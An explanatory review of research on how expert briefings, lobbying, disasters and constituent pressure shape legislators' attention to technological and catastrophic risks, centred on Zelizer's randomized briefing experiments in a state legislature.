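# How Briefings, Campaigns and Disasters Change Policymakers' Attention to Technological Risk

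## What policymaker attention is and how it is measured

Policymaker attention is the time and agenda space that legislators and other officials give to a problem. Political scientists study it because a legislature must notice a problem before it can act on it, and there are far more problems than any legislature can take up at once. Technological and catastrophic risks, such as reactor accidents, pandemics or failures of advanced artificial intelligence, compete for this space with taxes, schools, wars and other government business. These risks usually come to legislators' attention through expert briefings, campaigns or disasters. Researchers must decide what to count as attention before they can measure how much each of these changes what legislators know, say and do.

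"Attention" ordinarily refers to several things that can occur separately. A legislator may know about a risk and never mention it, or give speeches about it and vote against every remedy. There are five steps between ignorance of a risk and a law about it, and each has its usual measure.

| Step | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A policymaker knows of the risk and can say what it is | Surveys and interviews |
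| Attention | Policymakers spend time and agenda space on it | Hearings, speeches, questions, bills introduced |
| Position-taking | A legislator makes a public commitment short of a vote | Cosponsorship (adding one's name to another member's bill), signatures on statements |
| Vote | A legislator votes for or against a bill | Roll calls, which record each member's choice by name |
| Enactment | The legislature passes a law or pays for a programme | Statutes, and appropriations (laws that allot money) |

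Legislators do not always take these steps in order, so a recorded yes vote is weak evidence that a member knew what was in the bill. In 1971 Tom Moore, a member of the Texas House of Representatives, introduced a prank resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". The House passed it unanimously, without debate. *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer's dissertation on how state legislators form positions, describes this prank alongside more serious cases. Senator Jon Tester complained in 2017 that he received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. West Virginia's lawmakers meant to give teachers a smaller raise, but voted through the wrong version of a bill and gave them the full one.

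### What the measures miss

Awareness is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. Surveying legislators is slow and expensive, and researchers have to assume that the answers are truthful. Zelizer, who spent two years inside a state legislature, found that members were more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know.

Many researchers measure policymakers' attention by counting committee hearings, at which a panel of legislators questions witnesses in public. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) use hearings to study how Congress processes information, since hearings result from attention and also spread information through the institution. But committee and subcommittee chairs schedule the hearings, so the count may rise because one chair is interested, even if the chair's colleagues are not.

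Bills introduced are a closer measure of ordinary members' priorities. *Measuring Aggregate Policy Priorities of the U.S. House of Representatives* reasons that because Congress has little time, the mix of bills members sponsor should reflect what they put first. But most of those bills never leave their chamber, because the majority party controls which ones advance, and a member can file one mainly to please a few constituents. Speeches demand even less of a member, and many observers dismiss them as empty talk. *The Power of Economic Interests* argues that this goes too far, because a speech still demands something of the member who gives it, and interest groups can read it as a signal of support. Speeches are still poor evidence of how a member will vote on a specific remedy with a specific price.

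Cosponsorship is a firmer signal. In *Commitment and Consequences* (2013), Bernhard and Sulkin examined every cosponsorship decision in the 101st to 108th US Houses to find members who cosponsored a bill and then voted against it. Their findings, including what happened to these members afterwards, were consistent with the idea that cosponsoring is a commitment and that colleagues punish members who break it. But that commitment is tested only if the bill comes to a vote, and most bills never do, so a member can cosponsor many at little risk.

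Roll-call votes are a bad measure of influence for many purposes. They exist only for bills that leaders bring to the floor. Support for these bills may already be so high that nothing can raise it much, which limited what Zelizer could conclude from the roll calls in one of his experiments. Roll calls also suit the study of conflict, since a unanimous vote shows no disagreement for an analyst to explain. The political scientist John Wilkerson, in an interview for the University of Washington's *Fiscal cliff challenge explored in Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), complained that scholars had paid far too much attention to the issues that divide lawmakers.

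Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it lags behind policymakers' attention. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues point out in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009) that governments are slow to notice a new problem and slow to stop paying for it once it has shrunk. A large budget may therefore reflect attention from an earlier decade.

Evidence about one step therefore does not show that the next one happened. A campaign that reports a hundred meetings has made contact with a hundred offices, but it would need separate evidence to show that anyone in them could describe the risk a month later, and further evidence to show that anyone voted differently.

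### Why attention is scarce and comes in bursts

Legislators have more information than they can read, and too little time and staff. Zelizer concludes from earlier surveys and archival research that their difficulty is knowing what to trust. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists limited bandwidth, competing demands and urgent requests among the barriers that keep an issue off the agenda, the set of problems a legislature is actively working on. Old business also takes up time. Wilkerson and E. Scott Adler argue that expiring laws and salient events are key predictors of policy change in Congress. A risk that has no deadline and has not yet hurt anyone is therefore at a disadvantage when competing for legislators' attention.

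Governments handle many issues by dividing the work. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), by Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, describes small communities of specialists who handle thousands of issues at the same time, mostly out of public view, and make minor adjustments as circumstances change. The full Congress and the president can take up only one or a few issues at a time. Major change tends to come when an issue moves beyond the specialists and reaches the full Congress or the president.

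Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology, on this bottleneck. According to the theory, policy barely changes for long stretches and then changes a great deal in a short burst. This happens because rules, vetoes and habits create friction, which holds policy in place while pressure builds. Once urgency passes some threshold, the government rushes to make up for past neglect. If a problem worsens by one unit a year for ten years, a government that responded in proportion would add one unit of effort each year. A government slowed by friction would add nothing for nine years and ten units in the tenth. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this with an earthquake, in which two plates stick until they slip, and the slip is violent because of the accumulated strain, not because of a sudden increase in the push.

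Baumgartner and colleagues compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark by sorting bills, hearings, laws and budgets by topic and calculating how much each topic's share changed from one year to the next. If governments responded in proportion to thousands of largely independent problems, those changes should follow a bell curve. The theory predicts that friction produces more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would, and fewer moderate ones. L-kurtosis measures this pattern. It is about 0.123 for a bell curve and higher when the centre is more peaked and the tails are fatter. It was 0.21 for bills introduced in the US House and 0.23 for those in the Senate, 0.33 for House hearings and 0.27 for Senate hearings, 0.25 for statutes, and 0.48 and 0.54 for the two budget series.

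Changes in every American series are burstier than a bell curve would predict, which is good support for the general claim. Baumgartner and colleagues also claim that friction grows as an issue moves from the early stages of policymaking to the late ones, but the American figures support this less clearly. Hearings come in sharper bursts than statutes do, although a law needs far more people to agree, and the bursts become clearly sharper only at the budget stage.

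The threshold also varies, falling when legislators are already dealing with a related issue and rising during a war or an economic crisis, when few other issues get attention. So nobody can name a level of danger at which a government will respond. In the 2006 essays, Baumgartner and colleagues conceded that although the theory implies a burst is under way somewhere almost all the time, it cannot predict when a given issue will have one or how it will end.

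John Kingdon, an American political scientist, approached the same lurches from the side of the people who try to exploit them. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study mainly of health and transport policy, he argued that three separate "streams" have to meet before policy changes markedly. Cairney and Jones, in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (2016), set them out as follows:

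- In the problem stream, attention lurches towards one problem out of the many that might have received it, sometimes after a disaster and sometimes because a good solution already seems to exist.
- In the policy stream, specialists propose, amend and recombine solutions until their colleagues find them acceptable, which takes far longer than a shift of attention.
- In the politics stream, policymakers acquire the motive and the opportunity to act, for instance through a change of government or of the national mood.

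A policy window is the short period when all three coincide. A workable proposal takes years to develop but a window may last only weeks, so the people Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs prepare their solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to. He likened them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they can prepare for a window but cannot create one.

Kingdon and the punctuated-equilibrium school disagree about how much slow preparation a policy change needs. Kingdon expects a proposal to need years of what he calls softening up, while Baumgartner and Jones allow that policy can change quickly when an issue moves to a committee or agency with no commitment to the old policy. If Kingdon is right, a briefing in a quiet year may have no visible result and still help decide what passes after a crisis five years later, and a study of a single session would miss that effect.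 But his framework is easy to misuse. Cairney and Jones observe that a researcher can apply it without a codebook or a hypothesis, and almost any law can be described afterwards as a meeting of the three streams.

### How a bill can have attention and still fail

A hypothetical bill, the Grid Storm Act, would require electricity companies to protect their largest transformers against solar storms. After a minor storm knocks out power in two states, four committees hold nine hearings within three months. Sixty members of Congress give speeches, eleven introduce rival versions, and 150 cosponsor the main bill. By every measure of attention and position-taking, the bill is one of the year's successes.

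Then the companies ask the Treasury to pay, while the budget committee wants the companies' customers to pay. Two committee chairs each claim jurisdiction over the bill. The leadership has floor time for only three bills before the recess, and one of them has to fund the government. The session ends without a vote, so the 150 cosponsors never have to show whether they really support the bill. A researcher who looked only at roll calls, statutes and appropriations would find no trace of any of this.

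In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was strong, but there was no agreed proposal and leaders had no strong motive to choose among the rival ones. The publicity may even have made a law harder to pass. On the Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, the political scientist John Lovett describes a spiral in which coverage draws backbenchers into an issue, their involvement makes it more prominent, and leaders then find it harder to pass a bill. Baumgartner and Jones regard a place on the agenda as necessary for major change but not sufficient. High attention followed by no law is therefore an ordinary outcome and does not by itself show that legislators were insincere.

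### Why catastrophic risks are a hard case

Few people base their vote on solar storms or most other disasters. Birkland, in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), calls natural-disaster policy a "policy without publics", meaning that it relies on technical experts to move it forward. Legislators can check a claim about unemployment against what they hear from people who come to the district office. When they hear that a transformer might fail or a laboratory might leak, they mostly have to decide whom to believe, and an industry that dislikes the remedy can supply its own experts.

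The probability of a technological disaster is low, or experts dispute it, and a legislator who would rather do nothing can choose the lowest credible estimate. Few or no people are being harmed now. This makes attention especially hard to attract under the threshold model, in which a government reacts once some indicator becomes bad enough, because a disaster that has never happened has no monthly figure that could get worse.

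Timing makes the incentives worse. Suppose a disaster has a one per cent chance of striking in any year. The chance that it strikes during a two-year term in the US House is about 2 per cent, and during a six-year Senate term about 6 per cent. A member who votes to fund prevention will almost always face voters having spent money without a visible benefit, and if the prevention works, there may never be one. Some hazards are less disadvantaged than others. Large earthquakes return to the same places, and a sizeable profession of seismologists and engineers has pressed for action between them. A focusing event, Birkland's term for a sudden harmful event that the public and officials learn of almost simultaneously, can also quickly produce victims and a sense of urgency.

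### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Suppose a group of engineers takes a state version of the Grid Storm Act to a legislature of 100 members, 40 of whom already take an interest in electricity. The engineers invite every member to a briefing, and 40 come, 30 of them from the interested group. A blackout leads the news that same week. Four of the 40 attendees had cosponsored the bill before the briefing, and a month later 20 have. The engineers announce that their briefing won 16 cosponsors.

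In this example, the blackout alone would have led half of the interested members and a tenth of the others to cosponsor, and hearing the briefing raised those chances by ten percentage points. Nobody in the building could know either fact. Without the briefing, the attenders would still have produced 16 cosponsors, 15 from the 30 interested members and 1 from the other 10. The news therefore accounts for 12 of the increase of 16 cosponsors, and the briefing for 4.

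Comparing attenders with absentees is little better. Of the 60 members who stayed away, 10 cosponsor, or 17 per cent, against 50 per cent of those who came. The gap of 33 points is more than three times the true effect, because the two groups already differed before anyone spoke. This is selection bias, and it is not limited to this example. Kalla, in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what public opinion was, so those who seek out information are unusual. The supply of information is selective too, because party leaders and committees decide when to share what they know, as Zelizer notes.

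Inviting members at random deals with both difficulties. If the engineers pick 50 names at random and invite only those members, each half of the legislature will contain, on average, 20 interested members and 30 others, and the blackout will reach both halves alike. In the uninvited half, 13 members cosponsor, or 26 per cent. In the invited half, 20 members attend, at the same rates as before, and the briefing adds 2 cosponsors, for a total of 15, or 30 per cent. The difference of 4 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between members randomly assigned to receive an invitation and those who were not, whether or not they attended. Since 40 per cent of the invited members attended, dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the briefing's effect of 10 percentage points on those who heard it, provided that the invitation alone changed nobody's mind.

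Random assignment balances the two groups only on average. With 50 members in each, chance would typically shift the result by about 9 points in either direction, enough to hide an effect of 4 points. Zelizer addressed the small size of a legislature by randomising bills as well as people, so that the same legislator received a briefing on some bills and not on others. If a briefed member persuades an officemate in the comparison group, the measured effect also shrinks, unless the researcher has designed the study to detect such spillovers.

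Researchers cannot randomize much of what brings a risk to a legislature's attention. They cannot assign hurricanes, and a campaign that believes a danger is urgent will seldom leave half of the members uncontacted as a comparison group. Without random assignment, causes can be hard to separate, as in American crime policy in the late 1960s, which Baumgartner and colleagues examine in the 2006 essays. Press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together, during a period of disorder in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether coverage, concern or hearings were the primary cause, because each was reinforcing the others.

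## What briefings do to legislators' positions

In early 2015 Zelizer, then a doctoral student, began an unpaid internship with the Veterans Caucus of a state legislature in the American South that he has not named. A caucus is an informal group of legislators who share an interest, and it has no formal power to block or amend bills. With the leadership's consent, he ran an experiment much like the one the Grid Storm engineers needed. He briefed members on randomly chosen bills and later checked which bills each member had cosponsored.

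### Briefings on veterans bills

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports the results of the experiment, and Zelizer's dissertation gives the details. The experiment covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 bills meant to help veterans. Zelizer drew four bills for each member and went through a one-page report on each bill in a private meeting. All 76 agreed to meet, and he saw 74 in person.

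A typical report dealt with a state scholarship that stopped once a student had taken a set number of credit hours. Students training to become military officers took extra courses, so they reached the limit a semester or two early. The report described this problem, the current law, and the proposed exemption, which would cost more than $200,000 a year, and it listed the sponsors. Zelizer left out what other politicians and interest groups wanted, and he told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

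Pairing each of the 76 members with each of the 16 bills gives 1,216 pairs. Members cosponsored the bill in 8.1 per cent of the 912 pairs without a briefing and 13.5 per cent of the 304 pairs with one, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Adjusting for each bill's popularity and each member's cosponsoring habits gives a difference of 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4). The headline figure, a 60 per cent rise over the baseline, is the same result expressed as a ratio.

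An effect of five percentage points means one added cosponsorship for every 20 times a member hears about a bill, though the confidence interval runs from 12 to about 60. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer likewise said that talking to 20 legislators convinced one. Each of his meetings covered four bills, so about five meetings produced one added cosponsorship. A campaigner with a single bill would expect to need about 20. Briefing every member of a 99-member chamber would add about five cosponsors.

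One of the 16 bills had a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and the briefings on that bill were critical. Among members who had not heard the criticism, 78 per cent cosponsored the bill and 93 per cent voted for it. Among those who had, cosponsorship was 16 points lower and votes in favour were 17 points lower, although the sponsor had by then corrected the error and was asking for support on the floor. This suggests that members were responding to what the briefing said about the bill, and not just to a friendly intern's attention. But the standard errors are 12 and 9 points, and Zelizer warns that he singled out the bill after the fact.

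The flawed bill also distorts the headline ratio. The published percentages imply that 43 of the 55 unbriefed members cosponsored it, which is more than half of the unbriefed group's 74 cosponsorships. Without that bill, the cosponsorship rates are 3.6 per cent for unbriefed pairs and 9.9 per cent for briefed ones. Excluding it widens the gap only slightly, from 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points, but the briefed rate goes from 60 per cent above the unbriefed rate to nearly three times it. The difference in percentage points is therefore safer to apply in other settings.

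Why should a page of facts make members more supportive on average, when facts could equally put them off? Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, sets out a simple model, in which members dislike uncertainty as well as policies far from their own views:

expected utility = −(expected content of the bill − member's preferred policy)² − variance

A member's score for a bill is minus the squared distance between the member's preferred policy and the bill's expected content, minus the variance, which measures how unsure the member is about what the bill would do. The member supports the bill if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that policy runs from 0 to 1 and that members know only that the bill lies somewhere on that scale, so its expected content is 0.5 and the variance is about 0.083. If the threshold is −0.05, a member who prefers 0.4 scores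 −0.093 and does not support the bill. A briefing that cuts the variance to 0.02 raises that score to −0.03, and the member supports it. The same briefing raises the score of a member who prefers 0 from −0.333 to −0.27, which is still below the threshold.

The data roughly fit this explanation. Zelizer measured each member's similarity to a bill's sponsor by how often the member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Briefings made little difference to members with low similarity, but at average similarity they raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. The pattern is statistically significant only when he measures similarity in the same session as the experiment, and the briefings could have affected that measure. Using the previous session gives a result in the same direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

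Members might also have signed only because the meeting reminded them that a bill existed. Zelizer argues against this because the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, where everyone had to notice them (5.8 points), as for bills that died in committee (5.2 points). But he did not test what members knew before or after the meeting, so the experiment shows that the positions they took changed and gives only indirect evidence that their understanding did.

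### How a briefing spreads to colleagues

Legislators have long told political scientists that they practise cue-taking, adopting a position because a trusted colleague holds it. In two interview studies from the 1970s, members said that cues mattered to between 40 and 75 per cent of their votes. These reports are hard to verify because colleagues who talk to each other tend to agree anyway. Shared offices in the statehouse gave Zelizer a way around this problem. Most members shared a suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party, and their assistants sat together in a common front room. He chose at random which members to brief, so chance also determined which members had an officemate who had heard the briefing.

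Zelizer returned in 2016 to brief members on 16 new veterans bills, this time ensuring that no two officemates were briefed on the same bill. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* pools the two years, and the version in his dissertation covers 2,080 member-bill pairs from shared offices. A direct briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9), and having an officemate who had been briefed raised it by 3.5 points (1.6). Dividing the second effect by the first gives a spillover of 79 per cent. Zelizer rounded this to 80 per cent in a summary for a London School of Economics blog but put it at about 60 in the 2022 interview. Both effects are uncertain enough that their ratio is consistent with either figure.

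The results for the two years differ more than the pooled result suggests. In 2015 alone, the supplementary estimate for having a briefed officemate is 0.0 points (1.9), so the evidence for cue-taking comes almost entirely from 2016. The raw effects that year were 16.7 points for a staff briefing and 18.0 for an officemate's, but the random draw had given the staffer too many briefings on two bills that were popular anyway. After Zelizer added covariates, which in effect compare members' choices on the same bill and allow for how readily each member signs, the effects shrank to 4.4 points (3.7) and 6.4 points (3.0). About three quarters of the apparent effect of a staff briefing was therefore due to chance, and the remainder was not distinguishable from zero in that year alone.

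An outside advocate gave other members the same information in 2016. His briefings had an estimated effect of 1.4 points before the adjustment and 0.7 after it (3.6), which is small compared with the staffer's. The officemates of the members he briefed became 4.4 points more likely to cosponsor, but that could also be chance, and it would be strange for the briefings to affect officemates when they hardly affected the members who received them.

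Zelizer found cue-taking on bills that reached the floor (8.6 points, standard error 2.9) but hardly any on bills that failed in committee (0.3 points, standard error 1.9), which is consistent with members asking a friend for advice only when they have to vote. The effect also took time to appear. Members heard the briefings between weeks five and eight of a session of about fourteen weeks. Zelizer reports that their own cosponsorships began to diverge from the comparison group's in week eight or nine, and their officemates' around week ten or later, so a count of signatures two weeks after a briefing would have missed much of the effect.

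There is some evidence that cues also matter in the US Congress. In the same interview for the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Christian Fong described what happens when a member joins a committee in the middle of a session, usually because someone has died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who regularly cosponsored that member's bills then vote with the member about 3.9 more times over the session. Fong did not randomise the appointments, but fewer other things change at the same time because they happen between elections. His result concerns roll-call votes, so it adds to Zelizer's evidence on cosponsorships. It also suggests that briefing one committee specialist may affect several votes that briefing a newcomer would not.

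### Four lobbying experiments with no effect

The outside advocate of 2016 was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on a public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports his briefings as the first of four experiments. The other three took place in a different legislature, a well-staffed, full-time one in the Northeast. They included nearly every member of both chambers, and two professional lobbyists for higher education delivered the messages.

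| Experiment | Sender and method | Public support without the information | Public support with it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016 | College's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017 | Same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| March 2018 | Trade association president, by email | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

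The 2016 veterans experiment measured cosponsorship. The college lobbyists wanted support for items in the state budget, which members cannot cosponsor, so they asked for tweets instead. In the two experiments with the college's own lobbyist, every member received the request by email, and randomly chosen members also got a one-page research report. Adding the report had no detectable effect, but these experiments could not test whether the email itself worked, because every member received it. The last experiment could test this because its control group was not contacted, but nobody in either group tweeted. With no tweets from the 96 members contacted, the true response rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

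Sending the report in both years did not help either. Among pairs of a member and a budget item that got the report both times, 1.2 per cent (one tweet) ended in a tweet, against 2.4 per cent (two tweets) of pairs that never got it.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. Their best evidence is the veterans experiment, in which both gave members the same information in the same session. The staffer's briefings had an adjusted effect of +4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. This effect was about 5 points higher than the lobbyist's, with an uncertainty of nearly 4. The experiment is therefore consistent with their conclusion but doesn't establish it. Including the 2015 result strengthens the evidence for the staffer, but the comparison then no longer holds the year and the bills constant.

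The researchers consider most of the obvious explanations for why the lobbying appeared to have little effect, but none covers all four experiments. Some offices may never have seen the emails, though a few replied, including two whose staff reported that the member had publicised their support. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is still drafting the bill or deciding whether it gets a hearing. In 2018, dozens of colleges were already lobbying for student aid, so one more letter may have made little difference. A more general reason to doubt large effects is that scholars have credited donors, party whips, news coverage, constituents and lobbyists with strong influence on legislators, and these effects cannot all be large and consistent at once.

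Other studies have found that lobbying can work in some settings. As Camp and colleagues relate, Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislative staff on an education budget item raised their legislators' public support for it by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. The same pitch made in the capitol building had no such effect. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staffer had no effect, although there were signs that calls from constituents did better. If the dinner made the difference, the extra influence came from the relationship rather than the facts.

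### Discussion among legislators

Legislators can also brief each other. In the statehouse, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members let Zelizer choose at random which of their bills they would present at its meetings. The sponsor of a bill to let buses use the hard shoulder, for example, would explain it, name the roads, cite the practice's safety record in another state and take questions. Nine members with a total of 25 bills took part in the first of these experiments. Among attendees from the other party, 38 per cent cosponsored the chosen bills and 10 per cent cosponsored the others. Among attendees from the sponsor's own party, the figures were 10 and 2 per cent. It seemed that a conversation could have the most effect between members who normally hear least from each other.

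Later data did not confirm that large gap. Zelizer published a version in 2022 that includes a second experiment, and *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023) reanalysed it. Discussion raised cosponsorship by 2.0 points across the chamber (standard error 1.6) and by 4.9 points among members who attended (standard error 3.0). The increases were 5.9 points for attendees from the other party and 4.2 points for those from the sponsor's own party, which are too close to tell apart. Among caucus members, support for the chosen bills was still roughly double that for the rest, according to PoliSciData's *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*.

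Lee-Whiting and colleagues got similar estimates with other weights and other models. But whole bills were selected at random, so a hundred members' decisions about one bill are not a hundred independent tests. When the researchers account for this, the results are less secure, and most of the differences among the subgroups lose statistical significance.

Neither passage nor amendments changed measurably. In the first experiment, the chosen bills were 5 points less likely to pass, but the standard error was 18 points, so a large effect in either direction could have gone undetected. Individual support is much easier to study because each bill provides dozens of cosponsorship decisions but only one outcome on passage.

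Legislators can discuss a policy in caucus without foreseeing who will object to it, as happened with one bill outside the experiment. A first-term Democrat presented the caucus with a proposal to require booster seats for children up to age twelve. A Republican at the meeting cosponsored the bill, and it passed the House with the support of two thirds of members, including most Republicans. Tea Party activists, conservative radio and social media then attacked it as government interference with parents. The legislature recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, with two thirds of the House now opposed. Zelizer reports that the Republican withdrew his name and that colleagues punished the sponsor by obstructing his other bills.

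### Research evidence, party labels and prior beliefs

Researchers have also tested whether policymakers use scientific evidence when someone brings it to them. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues studied the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, an American programme that connects researchers with congressional offices working on child and family policy. They randomised which offices and which researchers took part. The chosen offices later said that they valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used more research evidence. This is rare evidence from Congress, but staff may have rated research more favourably because researchers had just helped them, and a bill that cites research is not necessarily better or more likely to pass.

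In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether research findings change policy as well as beliefs. In experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, they found that mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They then told some mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. This made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. It is the clearest case of information changing what a government does, but the policy was unusually easy to adopt, because a mayor can send letters without assembling a majority and the letters bring in money.

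Party labels affect whether officials want information about a policy. Miguel Pereira worked with a non-profit group that was promoting new policies to local representatives in the United States, and randomised whether the message said that Democrats, Republicans or both had endorsed them. Officials showed more interest when the endorsement came from their own party, even in competitive districts, according to PoliSciData's *Legislators' Interest in Policy Varies by Party Endorsement*. Policies endorsed by both parties drew less interest than those endorsed by one. That is a problem for campaigners who mainly advertise bipartisan support, although officials who are interested in a policy may still not vote for it.

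Officials who are given evidence may still accept what supports their existing beliefs and find fault with the rest, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues tested for it with survey experiments that asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information bearing on their existing attitudes. Those attitudes biased the politicians' answers. Giving them more evidence made their prior attitudes matter more, although the researchers had expected it to eventually overwhelm the bias.

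This is consistent with the veterans experiment. Few legislators start out opposed to scholarships for trainee officers, so a clear one-page briefing can settle an open question. The Danish study gave people evidence on subjects where they had already taken a side. Even with veterans bills, briefings seem to have worked mainly on members who were inclined to agree. Zelizer accepts that better information can therefore widen the divide in a legislature, because it helps likely supporters commit themselves while leaving likely opponents' positions unchanged.

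### Why some briefings work

The largest and best-estimated effect came from a caucus staffer's briefings, while the null results came from briefings by advocates. The staffer's nonpartisan role may explain the difference, since the caucus drew members from both parties and theories of legislative information predict that such a group will be more credible than a single advocate. But Zelizer himself was the only staffer, and nobody knows how much of the effect came from his role and how much from him personally. Researchers would learn more by testing a second staffer in another state than by reanalyzing the same briefings.

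The setting probably also helped. Of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists in that state, none represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier, and the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored then fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. Zelizer attributes the drop to the loss of a source of information, which his briefings partly replaced. The college lobbyists, by contrast, wrote to a legislature with plenty of staff about programmes it had funded before.

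A specific request is not enough by itself. The emails in the Northeast asked for a particular tweet, and in 2018 supplied the hashtag, but almost nobody complied. In the successful cases, officials had an available action that they had little reason to refuse. The veterans briefings gave members a pending bill that they could sign that week if they liked what they heard, and the Brazilian mayors also had something definite they could do.

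The citizen advocate met members face to face and had no measurable effect, although meeting in person seems a plausible advantage over email. The effect of timing is harder to judge because no experiment has varied the date of a briefing while keeping everything else the same. The staffer reached members while bills were pending, with weeks left in the session, whereas the college lobbyists wrote when the budget items were already heading for the floor.

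### From veterans bills to catastrophic risks

Zelizer doubts that his one-page reports would change a US senator's position on a famous and bitterly contested law. Solar storms and laboratory leaks suit briefings better in one respect, because many members have never formed an opinion about them. As long as a risk is obscure and its remedy is cheap, it resembles a veterans bill that no lobby supports or opposes.

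The resemblance is weaker when the remedy costs money. If a five-point effect held in the US House, briefing all 435 members on the Grid Storm Act would add about 22 cosponsors to the 150 it already had, but the briefings would not settle whether companies or their customers should pay. The scholarship bill for trainee officers probably failed because it cost more than $200,000 a year, though few members would have wanted to oppose it in public. An industry facing billions in costs would also send its own briefers. None of the experiments gave the same legislators two opposing briefings, which a member would face in a serious fight over regulation.

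In Zelizer's model, support rises because a briefing removes uncertainty about what a bill does, and this mechanism also fits catastrophic risks badly. An expert can explain exactly which transformers a bill would protect but cannot honestly remove the uncertainty about whether a storm will come in the next decade. A careful account of the disagreement on that question may leave the member less sure than before. The Danish results suggest that more evidence could make things worse if the member already distrusts regulation.

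Cue-taking might extend a briefing's influence to legislators who did not attend, but it follows existing friendships. No member in Zelizer's study shared an office with someone from the other party. If members of one party are the first to pay attention to a risk, interest in it may therefore spread within that party and become identified with it, which would make members of the other party harder to reach.

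Campaigners against catastrophic risks usually choose whom to brief and count the commitments that follow. ControlAI, an advocacy group that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, publishes success rates of this kind without a randomly chosen group of unbriefed lawmakers for comparison. Counting this way in the 2015 experiment would have attributed 41 cosponsorships to the briefings, although about 25 of them would have happened anyway.

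## Pressure from constituents through letters, polls and protest

A successful briefing changes what a legislator knows about a bill, but voters can influence the legislator without adding to that knowledge. Legislators often have only a vague idea of what their constituents want, which they infer from the letters, calls and visits they happen to get. If a poll or a protest corrects that idea, legislators see the electoral risk of their position differently and may change it.

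### The electoral cost of a position

Suppose the Grid Storm Act would add a small charge to electricity bills. A member represents 100,000 voters, of whom 65 per cent favour the bill and 35 per cent oppose it. One supporter in 100 would choose a candidate because of the bill, as would one opponent in 20. Voting yes would then gain the member 650 votes and lose 1,750, a net loss of 1,100 even though most voters favour the bill.

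A poll that asked only whether people supported or opposed the bill would show the member the 65 per cent but not the loss. Letters and protests are better evidence of how much people care, because they take an hour or a day of someone's time. But they come only from people who chose to act, so they are poor evidence of what the whole district thinks. The member could use both kinds of evidence without learning anything about solar storms. A vote won this way therefore doesn't show that the member is aware of the risk, and the member has little reason to keep supporting the bill once voters lose interest.

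### Experiments with polls, emails and phone calls

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

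In the appendix to *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) estimates that receiving the results lowered the probability of voting for the bill by 16 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 2). In districts where support for the bill was low, the probability fell by 37.5 points, though the size of the fall is very uncertain (5 to 67.5). In districts where support was high, it rose by 5 points, which could easily be chance (from a fall of 22.5 points to a rise of 35). Legislators may have assumed that voters liked the bill, in which case only those who learned otherwise had a reason to change their vote.

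The New Mexico legislators received polling without having to ask for it, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Kalla's finding that most state legislators did not care to learn what public opinion was. A legislator who would never request a poll may still find it hard to ignore one that arrives shortly before a vote.

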